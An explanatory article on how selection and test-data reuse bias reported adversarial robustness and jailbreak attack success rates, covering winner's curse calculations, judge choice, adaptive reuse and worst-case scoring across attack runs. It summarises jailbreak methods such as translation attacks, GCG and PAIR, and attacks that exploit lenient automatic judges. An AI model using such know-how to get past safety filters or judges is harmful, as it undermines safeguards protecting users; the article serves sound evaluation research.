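# Validation data and final test data in reports of adversarial robustness

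## Development data and final test data in robustness evaluation

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct or safe outputs while somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the system on a set of examples and counting how often the attack works. Before publishing the count, they have usually tried many versions of the attack or the defence, often on those same examples, and kept the version with the best result. If they used the same examples to choose the version and to report its result, the result on new examples may be worse.

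*Development data* are any data whose results influenced a choice, whatever the set is called. A *final test set* is data that influenced no choice before the researchers computed the reported score on it. A *held-out estimate* is a score computed on data that were not used to train or choose the thing being scored.

Most machine learning courses teach students to divide data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training, which settings to use, and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. They use the test set last, to represent the data the system will receive in use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial aimed largely at biomedical researchers, count anything used for early stopping or tuning as development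 data and reserve the word "test" for data with no role in developing the model.

In everyday usage, the terms "validation set" and "test set" are less strict. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and actuarial work, notes that practitioners often fail to distinguish them, and the guide itself uses the test set to choose the best of a few final models. Image researchers, conversely, use a validation set for final testing when they report scores on the "validation" photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

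### Use decides the status of a set

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, shows how a set called "test" becomes development data. A researcher splits the data in three and trains nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new item by a majority vote among the K most similar training items. The researcher uses the validation set to choose the best K, then computes the chosen classifier's error on the test set. The result is disappointing, so the researcher trains some neural networks, picks one using the validation set, and computes its error on the same test set. The network does better, so the researcher adopts it and reports its test error.

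That error is a biased estimate because the researcher used the test set to choose between the two methods. Each measurement was sound, but the researcher kept the lower error, which may be lower partly because of luck with those particular items. That luck will not carry over to new items. If the researcher had decided at the outset to use the neural network regardless of its score, the same number would have been a held-out estimate.

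By Seldin's reasoning, a set is development data for a model choice if swapping one of its items for a fresh one from the same source could have changed which model the researcher chose.

*Dataset splitting*, a Cambridge teaching handout, has a longer story with numbers. A researcher keeps 100 of 1,000 items for testing and finds that an existing method A gets 68% of them right while the researcher's own method B gets 64%. A changed setting brings B to 62%. After eight experiments B reaches 77%, and the researcher stops and writes it up. Now suppose that both methods reliably classify 40% of all items and merely guess on the other 60%. Each then has a true accuracy of 70%, and the changes to B only reshuffled which guesses came out right. With enough reshuffling, B will sooner or later beat A by a wide margin on those 100 items. (How wide a margin to expect depends mostly on the number of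 tries and the number of items.)

The eight experiments are a case of *adaptive reuse*, in which researchers query the same data repeatedly and use each result to design the next variant. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) explains that a test set used this way becomes an implicit part of training. Seldin recommends keeping fresh data "in a locker" until the final evaluation, or else correcting the score mathematically for the selection.

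### Robust accuracy, attack success rate and the judge

A robustness score means little without a stated *threat model*, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A common threat model for small colour images gives attackers full knowledge of the classifier, lets them change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, and counts any wrong label as a success.

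*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack within the threat model, and *robust error* is the remaining share. Strictly, an input should count as correct only if no permitted change makes the model misclassify it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, point out that nobody can generally compute this exactly. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. Testing on unused images does not fix this problem, because a weak attack overstates robustness whether or not the images have been used before.

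For large language models, the usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR). The evaluator collects harmful requests that the model should refuse, which benchmarks call *behaviours*, and applies a jailbreak, a technique for getting the model to comply anyway. The ASR is the share of requests on which the attack achieves its goal. A *judge*, either a person or an automatic classifier, decides whether a response achieves that goal. If the attacker may draw several responses to one request, a common convention counts the request as a success if any of them does.

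The choice of judge, the method used to decide whether an attack succeeded, can affect the results more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three language models on 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of the eight under the phrase matcher and last under the language model. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

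### What an evaluation samples besides inputs

The familiar precaution is to split the images or requests into development and test sets, but a robustness score also depends on the attacks, target models, judges and random seeds chosen. A team can use any of these for tuning, or hold some out until the final test.

| What the evaluation samples | Used for tuning | Kept unused |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (images or requests) | The team compares settings on them | The team first runs them after fixing the setting |
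| Attacks | The team trains or adjusts the defence against them | They enter only once the defence is final |
| Target models | The attacker develops the attack on them | The attacker applies the finished attack to them |
| Judges | The attack's search keeps whatever they accept | They score only the finished attack |
| Random seeds | The team runs several and keeps the best | The team runs new ones at the end and reports them all |

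*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this distinction. In its notation, a jailbreaking method takes a system L₀, a set of prompts D₀ and a judge J₀, and produces a set of prompt transformations. The researcher then scores these transformations on a system L with prompts D and a judge J, each of which may be the same as its counterpart or different. So describing an attack success rate (ASR) as "held out" is incomplete without specifying which of the three differed.

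Testing a defence on new requests does not show how it copes with a new attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of R2D2, a model trained against an attack called GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters that pushes the model to begin its answer with a prescribed sentence of agreement. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim at the same prescribed sentences, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Carlini and colleagues also warn that researchers tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, on existing defences, so a new defence may withstand them without being robust. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that an attack's success rate varies substantially with parameters such as the prompt template and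 the number of conversation rounds, yet papers tend to report only a few combinations of these.

Target models also become less useful for evaluation when they are reused. Croce and colleagues observed that researchers kept testing new image attacks on the same two publicly available families of defended models. They suspected that some attacks had already overfitted to these models, but did not measure whether this had happened.

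An attack can overfit to the automatic judge that scores it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes one attack that uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search, and another that samples up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to err in the attacker's favour. The study compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance. However, people labelled only responses that an additional automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all responses could be higher.

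Using a second classifier as the judge doesn't guarantee an independent check. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran an attack that selects its best response with one classifier and scores it with another. When they used the scoring classifier for selection too, the attack success rate was only modestly higher. The two classifiers had the same kind of training on different data from the same source, so the small gap may mean that reusing the judge did little harm here, or that the classifiers were nearly the same, and the experiment doesn't show which.

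Seeds are the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, an attack's starting point or the wording of a sampled response. In the course slides *Proper evaluation protocols*, Fleuret reports 100 training runs on the MNIST handwritten digits with randomised starting weights. The error ranged from 0.82% to 1.3%, with a median of 1.0%. Fleuret lists seed selection among the forms of "cheating" in machine learning. Keeping the best of the 100 networks is fine, but its error on the digits used to select it is a development score. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), most jailbreak papers run a single seed and report the attack success rate (ASR) as if it were deterministic, which hides the seed's effect.

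What to hold out for the final test depends on what will be new when people use the system or rely on the claim. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with brain recordings. If the claim is about new people, 600 segments from 30 people provide only 30 independent cases. Similarly, applying ten attacks to each of 100 requests yields 1,000 attacked prompts, but only ten independent cases for a claim about unseen attacks.

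### Three questions for one score

A team's *candidate pool* is all the variants it compared before reporting one. Readers of the winning score may want to know which variant is best, how good the chosen variant is, or how good the whole tuning procedure is. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle another.

Finding the best variant only requires a ranking. If a judge overstates every variant's ASR by ten points, the order stays the same and the team still picks correctly. A validation set exists for this purpose, so comparing many variants on it is legitimate. The harm from a wrong pick is measured by *regret*, which is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the one picked (with the sign reversed where lower is better, as with a defender's ASR).

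How good the chosen variant is, by contrast, depends on the true score of the one filter or model that the team will ship. Both the ten points and the selection affect the estimate of that score. The *winner's curse* is the expected amount by which the best observed score in the pool exceeds the true score of the candidate picked. It can be large even when the regret is tiny, because a team choosing among near-equals loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one but may badly overstate how good it is. An untouched set of inputs removes this error if the team scores only the chosen variant on it.

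Baygin and colleagues distinguish a fixed prediction rule from the complete learning procedure that turns a dataset into a rule, including preprocessing and selection. The quality of the procedure matters to anyone who will tune again, such as a company that readjusts its filter for every new model. One final test scores only one outcome of the procedure, and another sample of development data might have led to another winner, so estimating the procedure's average performance requires repeating it. In nested cross-validation, the researcher sets aside one portion of the data, carries out the entire selection on the rest, scores the winner on the portion set aside, and repeats this for each other portion. By the formula in the tutorial, 20 candidate settings with five outer and five inner portions require 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits. That is a lot of computation in a field where, by Beyer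 and colleagues' count, GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for one request. Baygin and colleagues think the extra work may add little for a variant fixed in advance and scored once on a large untouched set.

### A running example

A team has built a filter that blocks suspected jailbreak prompts before they reach a language model. The team tests all 20 of the filter's possible settings on the same 100 validation prompts, keeping the attack, target model and judge fixed, and measures the attack success rate (ASR) for each one. It has no other prompts and wants to publish the lowest of the 20 ASRs as the filter's performance.

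Unknown to the team, every setting has a true ASR of 20%. This means that over an unlimited number of similar prompts, the attack would succeed against each setting 20% of the time. The settings differ only in which prompts they stop. On a particular set of 100 prompts, some settings will let through more than 20 attacks and others fewer, and the team will publish the lowest count.

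## Calculating how far a selected score overstates performance

The team in the running example measured the attack success rate of 20 settings on its 100 prompts and will publish the lowest. Each setting has a true rate of 20%, so the published rate will almost certainly be too low. We can calculate the average error.

### How unbiased scores become biased

A simpler case has two settings instead of 20. Suppose that each has a true ASR of 20%, and that on any given set of prompts its measured ASR is either 16% or 24%, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each measurement is unbiased, because 16 and 24 average 20. The team publishes the lower of the two. There are four equally likely outcomes, and the lower number is 16% in three of them and 24% only when both measurements are 24%. The published figure therefore averages 18%, which is below the true 20% because the team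 discards a 24% whenever it also has a 16%.

The general argument is no harder. Write a candidate's measured score as its true score plus noise that averages zero, and suppose that higher scores are better. The highest measured score in the pool is always at least as high as the measured score of any one candidate, including the candidate that is truly best. Its average must therefore be at least the true score of the best candidate:

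E[highest measured score] ≥ highest true score

The two sides are equal only if the truly best candidate always has the highest measured score. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of online experiments that compare versions of a product, derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions such as the maximum. For a defender's ASR, where lower is better, the lowest measured rate is, on average, no higher than the lowest true rate.

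### Winner's curse and regret

Suppose setting A has a true ASR of 18% and setting B has a true ASR of 20%. On the team's prompts, B happens to measure 14%, lower than A's measured ASR, so the team picks B and publishes 14%. That figure is 6 points below B's true ASR and 4 points below the true ASR of A, the best setting available. Picking B instead of A also makes the true ASR 2 points higher.

The 6 points are this draw's contribution to the winner's curse, and the 2 points are the regret. Berman and colleagues show that the gap between the published score and the picked candidate's true score always equals the gap between the published score and the best candidate's true score, plus the regret. Some studies use "winner's curse" for the gap to the picked candidate and others for the gap to the best one, so readers may need to check which gap a study reports.

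Regret doesn't depend on the published score, so it can make sense to use every available prompt to choose the setting, even though the chosen setting's score is then a poor estimate of its performance. Bootstrap and interval corrections are meant to fix that estimate afterward.

### The running example, solved

If an attack succeeds 20% of the time against each of 20 settings, a team that publishes the lowest measured attack success rate (ASR) will understate the true rate. Each rate, measured on 100 independent prompts, has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, and roughly follows a normal distribution. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The published ASR will therefore be about 12.5% on average, which is 1.87 × 4 ≈ 7.5 points too low.

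The exact binomial calculation for counts out of 100 gives 12.8%, close to the normal approximation. The usual 95% confidence interval offers little protection against this overstatement. Around a measured 12.5%, it runs from about 6% to 19% and misses the true value of 20%.

This calculation assumes that the settings have independent luck, as they would if each faced its own 100 prompts. In fact they all face the same ones. If the sample contains many clumsy attacks that any setting would stop, all 20 rates come out low together. Luck that moves every score equally cannot decide which setting wins. With a correlation of 0.6 between settings, 60% of the variance is shared in this way and only the remaining 40% affects the choice. The relevant standard deviation falls to √0.4 × 4 = 2.5 points, the winner's curse to 4.7 points, and the average published ASR rises to about 15.3%. (The shared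 luck still makes the published number less precise, but it pushes it up as often as down.)

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, a pair of them was both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. For two equally accurate classifiers, those figures imply a correlation of about 0.6. With the same correlation, two filter settings that each let through 20% of attacks would agree on about 87% of prompts, which a team can check in its own logs.

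Real settings also differ in quality. Suppose the true rates are spread around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, while the measurement noise is still 4 points and independent. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result, gives a formula that fits this case. The formula uses the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences, here 9/25 or 36%. The lowest measured rate averages 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points below the mean, but only 36% of that gap comes from true differences. So on average the team publishes 10.7% for a setting whose true ASR is 16.6%. The best setting in the pool averages 14.4%, so the regret is 2.2 points.

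If one setting is far better than the rest, the choice depends on luck less often. Suppose one setting has a true ASR of 10% and the other 19 have 20%, with luck again independent across settings. By exact calculation, with ties broken at random, the team picks the 10% setting about 79% of the time.

| True rates of the 20 settings | Published ASR | True ASR of the pick | Best true ASR | Winner's curse | Regret |
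|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20%, independent luck | 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 7.5 | 0 |
| All 20%, luck correlated at 0.6 | 15.3% | 20% | 20% | 4.7 | 0 |
| Spread around 20% by 3 points, independent luck | 10.7% | 16.6% | 14.4% | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| One at 10%, the others at 20%, independent luck | 9.6% | 12.1% | 10% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

(All entries are averages, rounded; the last two columns are in points.)

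In the bottom row, the team has about a one in five chance of shipping a setting that lets through twice as many attacks as the best one. The published 9.6% does not show this risk, because it is very close to the best setting's 10%.

Testing a single new setting can produce the same kind of error if the team publishes only favorable results. Suppose the new setting is truly 4 points worse than the old one, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points. The new setting will look better about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured difference overstates the new setting's relative performance by 6.1 points on average, according to the formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

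### More candidates, more prompts

The winner's curse grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The table gives its size in percentage points when every candidate has a true ASR of 20% and the candidates' sampling errors are independent.

| Candidates | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
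| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These figures use the normal approximation, which overstates the values in the bottom left corner because an attack cannot succeed fewer than zero times. The exact value for 100 candidates and 50 prompts is 12.8 points.

Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises the error by about a third, which a team can offset by using 1.8 times as many prompts. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Most of the error arises with the first few candidates, and choosing between just two on 100 prompts already overstates performance by more than 2 points.

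Seldin compares selection to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A larger group is more likely to include a good archer, but also more likely to include a poor one who hits the bull's-eye by accident. Seldin adds that similar candidates tend to be lucky together, so the number of candidates alone doesn't determine the risk of choosing a lucky one. A hundred checkpoints from one adversarial training run may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score.

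The effect also distorts comparisons between teams, because a team that tries more variants can outscore an equally good rival by a couple of points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes simulations in which reporting the best score on the data used for selection inflated a system's result by 1.5 points when its developers tried 3 variants and by 4.0 points when they tried 50. The ratio of the two, 2.7, matches the prediction from the normal distribution.

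### Bounds that do not assume normal noise

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) bounds the winner's curse for a pool of M candidates with unbiased scores, even when the noise isn't normal. If V is the sum of the candidates' noise variances, the largest noise term in the pool averages at most c√V, where the constant c depends on how the candidates' noise terms are related. The winner's curse cannot exceed this bound, because the selected candidate's noise is never greater than the largest in the pool. The regret cannot exceed it either.

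In the running example V is 20 × 4² = 320, so √V is 17.9 points.

| Noise across candidates | Constant c | c for M = 20 | Ceiling in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | √((M−1)/M) | 0.975 | 17.4 points |
| No pair negatively correlated | (M−1)/M | 0.950 | 17.0 points |
| Independent | √((M−1)/(2M)) | 0.689 | 12.3 points |
| Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) | (M−1)/√(M(2M−1)) | 0.680 | 12.2 points |

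Statisticians already knew the constants for arbitrary dependence and for i.i.d. noise, but the two in between are new. All four are "sharp", meaning that each is reached by some noise distribution, so none can be lowered without assuming more.

The distributions that produce the worst case are unusual. With arbitrary dependence, it arises when chance selects exactly one candidate each time, raises its score a lot and lowers all the others slightly. Independent candidates can't follow this pattern, because sometimes two get a large bonus at once and sometimes none does, so the largest possible overstatement is smaller. Ordinary noise stays well below that limit. For 20 candidates with independent normal noise, the constant would be 0.418, which gives the 7.5 points calculated above. The gap between ordinary noise and the limit widens as the pool grows.

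In an experiment on real language-model scores, Viakhirev and colleagues ran one model with 7 billion parameters in eight configurations, combining two sampling temperatures, prompts with and without worked examples, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. They scored every configuration on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and treated the results as the true accuracies. Then they simulated a small evaluation 20,000 times, drawing 64 questions at random each time. In one design all eight configurations answered all 64 questions, and in the other each configuration answered a different 8 of them.

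The winner's measured accuracy exceeded the best true accuracy by an average of 3.09 points with shared questions and 18.87 points with separate questions. Adding the regret, 0.44 and 2.54 points, gives a winner's curse of about 3.5 and 21.4 points relative to the true accuracy of the configuration picked. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern, with excesses of 1.1 to 1.8 points for shared questions and 6.9 to 13.7 points for separate ones.

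A team with a fixed number of prompts does better to run every candidate on all of them, even though the ceiling is higher for positively correlated noise than for independent noise. The constants apply per unit of variance, and splitting 64 questions among eight configurations makes each one's variance eight times as large. Noise from shared questions also cancels out when configurations are compared.

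The ceilings are too loose to use as estimates. For the shared MMLU-Pro questions, the ceiling was 14.86 points, almost five times the measured excess. The normal approximation was much closer, predicting 3.05 points, but it failed for candidates with accuracies near 100%. When all eight candidates in a pool had true accuracies above 95% and only 8 items each, it predicted excesses of 7.6 to 7.9 points, while the actual excesses were 2.1 to 2.4. An ASR near 0% causes the same problem, so an exact binomial calculation or a simulation would be safer for a strong defence with an ASR of 2% or 3%.

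The bounds also leave out several sources of error because they assume that each candidate's score is unbiased. A weak attack or a lenient judge would bias the score, and so would using earlier results on the same items to shape the candidate, which is how most tuning works. The experiment scored each configuration once and treated its result on the whole question set as fixed, so it did not measure noise from retraining or any difference between the test questions and real use. All its language-model candidates were versions of one model.

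### Adaptive reuse

The team with 20 settings listed them before it saw any results, but in adaptive reuse there is no list written in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, defines each new candidate as a function of all the earlier candidates and their scores.

For a fixed list of k candidates and n items, a standard result shows that the probability of any measured rate being off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 20 settings and 100 prompts, it guarantees with 95% confidence that no measurement is off by more than about 18 points. That guarantee is already weak, and the argument for it fails if the second candidate depends on the first one's score, because the second candidate then depends on the prompts used to test it.

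One can repair the proof by counting every candidate the researcher might have tried under every possible series of results. A test on 100 prompts has 101 possible scores, so 20 rounds could lead to as many as 101¹⁹ candidates, a 39-digit number, by the count Mania and colleagues use. The same formula then allows an error of 68 points, which is too large to be useful.

The weaker guarantee reflects a real danger. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about 100 yes/no questions submits 100 sets of random answers and sees the total score for each set. The best set gets about 62.5% right on average, which is the ordinary winner's curse. They then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and let all 100 sets vote on each question. The vote gets about 79% right on these questions but would get 50% on new ones.

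Each random set's score gives a little information about the right answers, and the vote combines this information across sets. Picking one winner uses only the set that scored highest by chance. In general, the error grows like √(log k / n) for a fixed list, but it can grow like √(k / n) with a strategy of this kind. Mania and colleagues point out that researchers do something similar in good faith when they combine the models that scored well into an ensemble.

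Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants learn nothing from small lucky gains. The bound on the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting on small samples. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), responding only to clear improvements also protects much less when a benchmark scores several criteria at once.

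### Replications that found little damage

If researchers regularly tuned their models to test data in the most damaging way possible, the best-known image benchmarks would have become useless years ago. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this had happened. CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet had been in heavy use for almost ten years, and people commonly tuned their models on the test images. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then ran a wide range of existing classifiers on the old and new images.

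Accuracy on the new test images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Random sampling could not explain drops this large. The remaining possible explanations were that the models had adapted to the old test images or that the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues tested whether reuse of the test set explained the drop in accuracy on new images by comparing models of different ages. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, although they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. A one-point gain on the old images went with a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

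The researchers also found direct evidence that image difficulty affected accuracy. When they built another ImageNet test set from the images that crowd workers had most often matched to their labels, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original when they chose images to match its level of agreement.

This design cannot detect an effect of reuse that is the same number of points for every model, because the trend would look the same with or without it. The study also measured ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under attack. It did include one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, whose ordinary accuracy lay on the same line as that of the other models.

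*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) provides a cleaner comparison, using 120 competitions from the machine learning platform Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides each test set into public and private parts. Participants see their public score after each submission but their private score only at the end. In most competitions the division is random, so harder data cannot explain a gap between the two scores.

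In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points either way and centred on zero. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically less than 1 point. The researchers set aside five competitions with larger gaps as outliers. One had a non-random split, one drew its data from only seven people, and the other three had public or private test sets of 90, 100 and 209 examples. The researchers suggested about 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

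*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring and presents the gaps between public and private scores as clear examples of overfitting. However, some of the competitions it plots were chosen because they had the largest gaps on the platform, so they are weak evidence about the typical competition.

The size of the Kaggle test sets explains a good part of the result. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error of a score was at most 0.1 points. Even if all the submissions had been equally good, with independent sampling errors, the best score would have exceeded its true accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The worst adaptive strategy could have produced an error on the order of √(35,247 / 249,344), or 38 points, but the observed errors were nowhere near that large. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary researchers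 don't behave like the person with the random answers, but it doesn't show that picking the best of 20 on 100 prompts is safe.

The similarity of the models is one likely reason they don't do worse, and the number of classes may be another. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that overfitting a test set takes more queries when each item has many possible labels, so yes/no problems are the easiest to overfit. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries.

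### Conditions in small security benchmarks

Jailbreak evaluations often use fewer requests than there were examples in the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers. Nguyen and colleagues compared their eight attacks on 50 requests. With so few requests, the winner's curse can inflate the best score among a handful of candidates by several points, even if nobody adapts the candidates to earlier results.

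The error is even larger when prompts are related. If 100 prompts consist of ten rewordings of each of ten requests, and a filter treats all rewordings of a request alike, the standard error is 12.6 points instead of 4.

A bigger difference is that the developer sees more than the theory of adaptive reuse usually assumes, which is a single score for each submission, with the labels hidden. On a public set of harmful requests, the developer knows the right answer to every item (refuse) and can read the prompts that got through. Suppose 12 of 100 attacks succeed and the developer adds a rule against the wording of each of those 12. The measured ASR drops to zero after one round, while the ASR on new prompts may barely move. The developer doesn't need a clever voting scheme to do this, and may see it as ordinary debugging.

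Keeping the items secret does not remove the problem if people can keep submitting. By 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If all 10,000 entries were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the top score would average nearly four standard errors above the true score, which on 100 tasks could be as much as 19 points. Real entries resemble one another and differ in quality, so the actual error was probably much smaller, but the scores on the reused set can't show how much smaller.

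## Separating the attacker's search from the researcher's tuning

Suppose the attack in the running example rewords each of the 100 prompts up to 50 times and keeps any version that gets past the filter. The team tries 20 filter settings and keeps the one with the lowest ASR. Both select the best result on the same prompts, but only the team's selection biases the published ASR, if real attackers can also make 50 attempts per prompt.

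A real attacker with a new request will again reword it up to 50 times, so a realistic ASR has to include that search. The team, however, ships one filter setting and doesn't choose again for each new prompt. That setting may have scored best on the old prompts because of luck.

### A maximum inside the average

In ordinary testing each input gives one result, and the evaluator averages the results. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness that adds a step:

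E over inputs (x, y) of [ max over permitted x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is an input with correct label y, f is the model, x′ is any altered version of x that the threat model permits, and L is a penalty for a wrong output. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each input before the evaluator averages the penalties. Optimising an attack on the test images is therefore part of computing the score.

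When tuning, the researcher first computes each variant's average score and then takes the maximum of those averages, which causes the winner's curse.

An evaluation can legitimately search for attacks on the test inputs if the threat model allows the attacker the knowledge and number of attempts that the search uses, and if the attacker would repeat the search for each new input. The developers must still not have used those inputs to develop the model. A test image can be attacked without becoming development data, but it becomes development data if the developers change the model in response to the attack.

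| What somebody searched or chose | Is the set still valid? | Which way the error runs |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts on one input | Yes, if real attackers have as many attempts | Too few restarts make the model look too robust |
| Worst result per input over several attacks | Yes, on the same condition | Weak or similar attacks make the model look too robust |
| One attack setting, tuned on the test inputs | Yes for a limit on the model's robustness; no for the attack's success on new inputs | The model may look too robust and the attack too strong |
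| A universal attack, picked on the inputs that score it | No | The attack looks too strong |
| A defence, tuned against a fixed attack | No for other attacks, even with new inputs | The defence looks too robust |
| A judge's threshold, set on the scored responses | No | Either way, depending on what the researcher wanted from the threshold |

### Five attack runs on ten inputs

This example has one model, ten inputs and five attack runs, A to E. The runs could use five different attacks, five settings of one attack or five random starting points. A dot marks an input on which the run succeeded.

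| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | ● | ● | | | | ● | | | | 4 |
| B | ● | | | ● | | | | ● | | | 3 |
| C | | ● | | | | ● | ● | | | | 3 |
| D | ● | | ● | | | | | | | | 2 |
| E | | ● | | | | | ● | ● | | | 3 |
| Any run | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | | 7 |

For seven of the ten inputs, at least one run succeeds, so the worst-case ASR per input is 70%. The best single run, A, has an ASR of 40%. The worst-case ASR can never be lower than that of the best single run, because every input that the best run breaks also counts toward the worst case.

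| Number | How the researcher gets it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Count an input if any of the five runs succeeds | An attacker who can make all five runs, and can tell when one has worked, breaks about 70% of such inputs |
| 40% | Report the run with the highest total | Run A broke four of these ten inputs |
| 20% | Pick the best run on inputs 1–5 (A, with three successes), then score it on inputs 6–10 | Run A breaks about 20% of new inputs |
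| 30% | Average all 50 results | An attacker who makes one of the five runs at random succeeds about 30% of the time |

(Ten inputs are far too few for any of these percentages to be precise.)

If the researcher fixed the five runs in advance, the 70% needs no further held-out inputs. Each test input got the same five attempts that a new one would get, and the researcher did not select a run by comparing totals. The 40% comes from selecting the run with the highest total. It understates the model's vulnerability, since the other runs broke three more inputs, and it probably overstates run A's success rate on new inputs.

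Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result across attacks for each input. They note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to this in practice, but they still prefer the per-input worst case, partly because it avoids statements such as "defence 1 is better against attack X and defence 2 is better against attack Y", which mean little if one of the attacks is weak.

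Jailbreak papers use overlapping names for these quantities. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all attempts, the share of requests on which any of N attempts succeeds, and the share on which any of several attack variants succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "top-1" for success by any variant and others use it for success by the best single variant. For the ten inputs above, the first meaning gives a "top-1 ASR" of 70% and the second gives 40%.

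### Restarts and repeated attempts

An attack on an image usually starts from a random point within the permitted range and searches from there. A second start may find an adversarial example (an altered input that the model gets wrong) that the first missed. If the first nine starts fail and the tenth succeeds, the model was vulnerable on that image all along, and the earlier attempts were too weak to show it.

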